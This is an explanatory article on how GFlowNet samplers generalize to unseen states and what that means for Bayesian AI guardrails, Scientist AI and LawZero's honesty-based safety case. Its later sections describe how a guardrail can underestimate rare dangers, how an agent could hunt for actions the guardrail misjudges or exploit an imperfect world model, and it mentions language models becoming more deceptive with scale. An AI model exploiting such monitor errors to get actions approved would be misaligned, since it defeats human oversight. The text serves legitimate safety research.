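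They then used the shuffled-reward test for memorization. Networks that learned the true rewards or the correct policy for them improved steadily from the start. With shuffled rewards or a random policy, the training loss stayed flat for a while and then suddenly dropped, a typical sign of memorization. The most informative case was the correct policy for shuffled rewards, which was harder to learn than the policy for the true rewards but showed no flat period. Shuffling destroys the pattern in the rewards but not the connections between graphs, so the policy evidently contains structure from both. Atanackovic and Bengio concluded that state flows may contribute to generalization, but the networks in this test learned policies and rewards, so the test provides only indirect evidence about flows.

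The strongest support for the state-flow hypothesis comes from training on a fixed collection of graphs. Atanackovic and Bengio picked graphs from the collection, took them apart at random to obtain trajectories, and trained on these instead of the sampler's own. GFlowNet losses allow this in theory, but the learned distribution was sometimes badly wrong on the two harder rewards, a result the final abstract describes as surprising. Yet the implied rewards, F(s) · P_F(stop | s), remained reasonable, even for hidden graphs.

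Both can be true because the implied reward depends only on the network's outputs at one graph, while the chance of producing that graph depends on every earlier step. If the learned flow at a graph is 10 and the probability of stopping there is 0.1, the implied reward is 1. Errors in earlier steps could make the sampler reach, and therefore produce, this graph half as often as it should, but the implied reward would still be 1.

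A learned flow can contain good information about hidden rewards. But Krichel and colleagues reported an advantage for DB in the sampling distribution, and that distribution was poor in the graph experiments. The same kind of training gave an adequate distribution on grids and short sequences, which suggests that small grids are too easy to reveal the problem.

A comparison in the 2024 preprint of the graph study comes closer to a direct test. Atanackovic and Bengio trained samplers with TB, flow matching and subtrajectory balance (SubTB), which applies the balance condition to every stretch of a trajectory, from single steps to the whole path. SubTB learns a flow for every state, flow matching learns a flow for every step, and TB learns neither. The table shows how well each sampler ranked the hidden graphs, measured by Spearman correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The "direct prediction"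 column is for a network trained only to predict rewards.

| Reward | Direct prediction | TB | SubTB | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Neighbors | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Cliques | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

TB ranked hidden graphs about as well as the two losses that learn flows. If learning flows helped much with unseen objects, the gap should have been clearer. Networks that copied the correct policy also recovered the target distribution somewhat better than networks that copied the correct flows.

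This evidence does not refute the hypothesis either. The comparison did not include DB, and a good ranking does not mean the sampler gives hidden graphs the right total probability. Atanackovic and Bengio also say they did not explicitly test generalization in samplers that learn from their own trajectories, because it is hard to keep states hidden from a sampler that explores freely. Krichel and colleagues attempted this on their grids, though with a much simpler reward.

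### Later comparisons of the losses

No paper from 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison of TB and DB on hidden states. Hu and colleagues analyzed both losses, but only theoretically. In *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training*, Niu, Wu and Qian (2026) used grids, biological sequences and other tasks to test a new way of estimating how far a policy is from its target, aiming to make training more reliable.

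Other recent work searches unseen regions instead of extrapolating to them. In *Avoid What You Know*, Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) trained a second sampler to find high-reward objects that the main sampler produces too rarely. The main sampler then learns from both sets of trajectories with TB. This can correct a wrong extrapolation once the second sampler reaches the region, but it doesn't measure how good the extrapolation was.

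Several papers report practical problems with DB. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) notes that DB makes credit assignment (working out which earlier steps caused an error) difficult. In *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026), DB converged so slowly that the researchers switched to a modified TB loss. Every state in their problem is a possible stopping point, as on the grid, so they applied TB to each initial part of a path as well as to the whole path. These results concern training speed, and a slow loss could still generalize better in the end. On a large problem, though, a sampler may never train long enough to show that advantage.

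The ranking of losses can also change with the size of the grid. *Enhancing Solution Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a small study without hidden states, compared TB, SubTB and a new loss. SubTB did worst on an 8-by-8 grid, while TB did worst on a 32-by-32 grid. Krichel and colleagues compared the losses only on grids with at most 30 squares on each side, so their results provide little evidence about which loss would generalize better to molecules or causal graphs.

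## Why does this matter for proposals to make AI safe through Bayesian inference?

Krichel and colleagues made no claim about AI safety. The connection comes from other work by Bengio and Whitammer on guardrails, systems that estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if that chance is too high. Such a guardrail would weigh more hypotheses about the world than anyone could list, so a trained network, possibly a GFlowNet, would have to supply the weights, even for hypotheses that never appeared in its training. If the network gives too little weight to a hypothesis that predicts disaster, the guardrail may allow a dangerous action.

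### The Bayesian argument

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a committee. Each member has a different theory of the world, and all the theories fit the available data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is harmful, the majority may outvote the one who is right. Following the most pessimistic member is safer, because the true probability of harm can't exceed the committee's highest prediction.

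Real theories differ in plausibility, so the simplest guardrail averages their harm predictions, weighting each theory by its posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues also propose two more cautious rules.

The maximization rule picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, and uses that theory's prediction. Suppose one theory has weight 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.001, while another has weight 0.1 and predicts 0.3. The products are 0.0009 and 0.03, so the guardrail's risk estimate is 30 percent, where averaging would give about 3 percent. With enough independent observations from a fixed distribution, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk, because the true theory eventually has the largest weight, and any theory with a larger product must then predict more harm. The theorem does not specify how many observations this takes.

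The shortlist rule does not need independent observations. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest harm prediction on the list. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this prediction is an upper bound on the true risk at all times. For a true theory with a prior of one in a million, 95 percent confidence requires α below one in 20 million. The rule may therefore depend on theories with very small weights, which are the hardest for a sampler to get right.

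Both rules assume that the true theory is among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues tested them in a game where an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a set limit causes an explosion. With α close to 0, the shortlist rule blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent died often when α was close to 1, because the rule rarely blocked anything. The game has only 1,024 possible reward vectors, so they could compute every weight exactly. The test therefore doesn't show how the rules perform when a network estimates the weights.

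### What amortized inference would do

Computing exact weights is infeasible for realistic sets of theories because it requires summing over all the theories, as computing Z does. In the oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and write that "a plausible answer would rely on amortized inference". They add that approximating the shortlist is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. Another open problem they list is how to "conservatively correct for the potentially dangerous errors" of a learned predictor and stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in it.

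GFlowNets have a larger role in Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Scientist AI would explain and predict events without having goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and its inference machine would answer questions by averaging over those theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest GFlowNet objectives, among other methods, for approximating both the distribution over theories and the distribution over answers. They would also use GFlowNets to propose informative experiments and to find short explanations that make an answer more certain.

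The inference machine learns largely from examples that the world model generates, so its developers can always produce more. Bengio and colleagues conclude that "scaling is only limited by computation, not by data". They expect more computation to bring the network closer to zero loss everywhere, at which point its probabilities would be exact. They call this an asymptotic guarantee. By contrast, they say, current language models become more prone to deception with more computation.

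They also describe how training can fail before that point. They compare the sampler to a visually impaired person searching for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Patterns in the terrain may suggest where unvisited mountains are, which is how they illustrate generalization. But unless the person visits every spot, "there is never any guarantee that they will find all of them". More computation helps only if it reaches the places training has missed, as with the hidden corner of the four-square grid.

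Bengio and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to give the system every theory that scientists have proposed, which covers known dangers but not ones that nobody has thought of. The other is to estimate the network's error and use a stricter threshold where the error may be large. They propose the second remedy for theories the network has roughly found but represents imprecisely. If the network has missed a theory entirely, the error estimate would itself have to generalize to a region without training data.

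### An invented example

Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1 percent chance of harm, and two hypotheses about an action remain. One has a posterior probability of 95 percent and implies that the action is harmless. The other has a probability of 5 percent and implies certain harm, so the correct risk is 5 percent. But the sampler has never trained near the dangerous hypothesis and gives it a probability of only 0.1 percent.

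| | Exact posterior | Sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless hypothesis | 95% | 99.9% |
| Dangerous hypothesis | 5% | 0.1% |
| Decision at a 1% threshold | Block | Allow |
| Chance that 100 draws include the dangerous hypothesis | 99.4% | 9.5% |

The total variation distance is only 0.049, yet the reported risk is 50 times too low. Averaging over many actions makes the error even harder to see. If the guardrail judges 999 other actions perfectly, its average error over all 1,000 is about 0.005 percentage points. Like the sampler that failed despite covering 90 percent of all sets, the guardrail can be accurate almost everywhere and still be wrong where it matters.

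The guardrail could add a safety margin to every estimate, but if the margin exceeds the threshold, it has to block every action. With a proof that the distance is at most 0.049, for example, the guardrail could raise its estimate from 0.1 to 5 percent and block the action, but it would have to block all the others too. A margin of 0.1 percentage points would be practical, but guaranteeing it through the inequalities behind Proposition 2 would require an expected on-policy loss of at most four trillionths, even with Z known.

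The cautious rules help in some cases. The maximization rule would select the dangerous hypothesis even at a weight of 0.1 percent, because the other hypothesis predicts no harm. With α = 0.01, the shortlist rule would keep the dangerous hypothesis at its correct weight of 5 percent but drop it at 0.1 percent. Both rules can use only hypotheses that the system has found, and this sampler produces the dangerous one about once in 1,000 draws.

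### Can these samplers scale?

In the Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried these inference methods only on specialized theories with short descriptions, and that it "remains to be shown" how to scale them further. Longer theories may need longer trajectories, and the 2024 preprint's length test gave mixed results.

The best-known step toward larger models came from Hu, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, with Bengio and Whitammer among the authors. A language model predicts the next word, so it can easily continue a text but not fill a gap in the middle. For a given beginning X and ending Y, the correct probability of a middle part Z is proportional to the probability of the whole text:

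P(Z | X, Y) ∝ P_LM(XZY)

The right side can serve as a GFlowNet reward because the language model can compute it for any proposed Z. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned language models this way, treating a chain of reasoning as the missing part between a question and its answer. They found the method effective compared with standard fine-tuning and reward-maximizing reinforcement learning, including on tasks with multi-step reasoning and tool use. Prompting the model is easier, but they note in their conference slides that it can be brittle.

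This shows that a pretrained language model can be turned into an amortized sampler, and its existing knowledge might help it generalize. But a model can do well on reasoning tasks while giving rare hypotheses the wrong weight. If the model is part of a guardrail, such an error could determine whether the guardrail blocks a dangerous action.

Later work has extended amortization to other tasks. The Scientist AI paper cites a 2025 method by Lee and colleagues that uses GFlowNets for automated red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter language model that learned to ask informative questions. Its success rate at Twenty Questions more than doubled, and it used less than a twenty-fifth of the computation of a competing method that plans each question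 as it is needed. The researchers also applied it to a medical diagnosis benchmark outside its training. This is encouraging for amortization in general, but the method uses ordinary reinforcement learning rather than a GFlowNet, and it learns which question to ask rather than how much weight to give each hypothesis.

Whitammer has also worked on getting reliable probabilities out of language models. IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*, the programme of an April 2025 workshop in Berkeley, lists Whitammer's talk "Amortised Inference Meets LLMs: Algorithms and Implications for Faithful Knowledge Extraction". In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) wrote that a language model's knowledge could support structured reasoning, but that accessing it in a probabilistically coherent way is "a difficult inference problem".

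### Can an agent exploit the errors?

An agent that benefits from getting its actions approved has a reason to look for those whose risk the guardrail underestimates, so the guardrail's rare errors matter more than they would if actions reached it at random. Similarly, the Scientist AI paper warns that an agent planning with an imperfect model of the world can find "false treasures", which exist only in the model. The paper proposes keeping many hypotheses instead of committing to one, but this only works if the sampler gives the right hypotheses enough weight.

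Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, call a model used for planning exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. They proved that this is almost unavoidable when an agent can choose from a continuous range of policies. If some small change to a policy raises its score in the model but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change are such a pair. If no such change exists, all policies must rank in the same order in the model and in reality. The problem remains even among nearly optimal policies.

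Small reversals may be harmless, so they also calculated how large one can be. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's prediction and reality for any single action, let h be the effective planning horizon in steps, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. Rearranging their formula gives the largest possible reversal:

ε = h(h − 1) / (h − 1 + 1/δ)

With δ = 0.049, the distance from the invented example, ε is about 0.09 for a horizon of 2 steps, where the highest possible total reward is 2. It is about 3.1 out of 10 for 10 steps and 83 out of 100 for 100 steps. So at 100 steps, one policy could score almost 83 points higher than another under the model but almost 83 points lower in reality.

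These are worst cases, and the theorem does not show that an agent would find such a pair. Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider small, rare reversals unlikely to be a serious safety concern. Their results also apply to an agent that plans with a single model in a finite environment, while a Bayesian guardrail combines many models and only vetoes actions. But they conclude that "low prediction error does not preclude ordinal failures", which is a reason not to judge a guardrail by its average accuracy. This is compatible with the oracle paper, also co-written by Whitammer, which leaves approximation error as an open problem.

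### LawZero's safety case

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero is developing Scientist AI, an approach Bengio summed up in an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours: "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety".

LawZero published a formal version of the argument in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a predictor that learns from data in which "someone claimed X" is distinct from "X is true". Its training never rewards it for what happens as a result of its answers. They argue that this makes hidden goals unlikely, and their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

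P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Among randomly initialized predictors, R is the largest share that is dangerous at any given level of training loss. C is the factor by which training can increase this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such errors.

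Their definition of honesty allows for mistakes, and they exclude harm caused by "honest but uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or compute". The invented example could be such a mistake, because the sampler has no hidden goal but never trained near the dangerous hypothesis. The theorem therefore addresses a different danger from the one that poor generalization creates.

Bengio and colleagues also say that their approach turns the usual generalization problem into "an optimization question". They measure safety relative to the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset, and more computation can bring the predictor closer to this posterior without new data. For an amortized sampler, however, this still includes the problem that Krichel and colleagues studied, because the sampler must also match the posterior on hypotheses that training never reached. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with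 enough computation, the predictor will almost never be confident where the posterior is not. But an agent could search for these rare cases, and the guarantee does not cover adversarial queries.

The paper answers several objections without naming critics who hold them. One objection is that the predictor may not generalize to factual questions in fields where its data contain mostly people's claims. Bengio and colleagues reply that training pairs each claim with a hidden variable for whether it is true, so the network gets practice with factual statements in every field. They expect the structure of language to extend this to new topics, but say that experiments must confirm it.

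Another objection is that exact inference is intractable and data are limited. Proponents answer that approximation errors may call for more caution but don't give the predictor a reason to influence the world. This addresses the worry about hidden goals, but a guardrail can still fail if it underestimates a real danger.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", but notes that its argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the paper's assumptions. Later in July 2026, it announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale.
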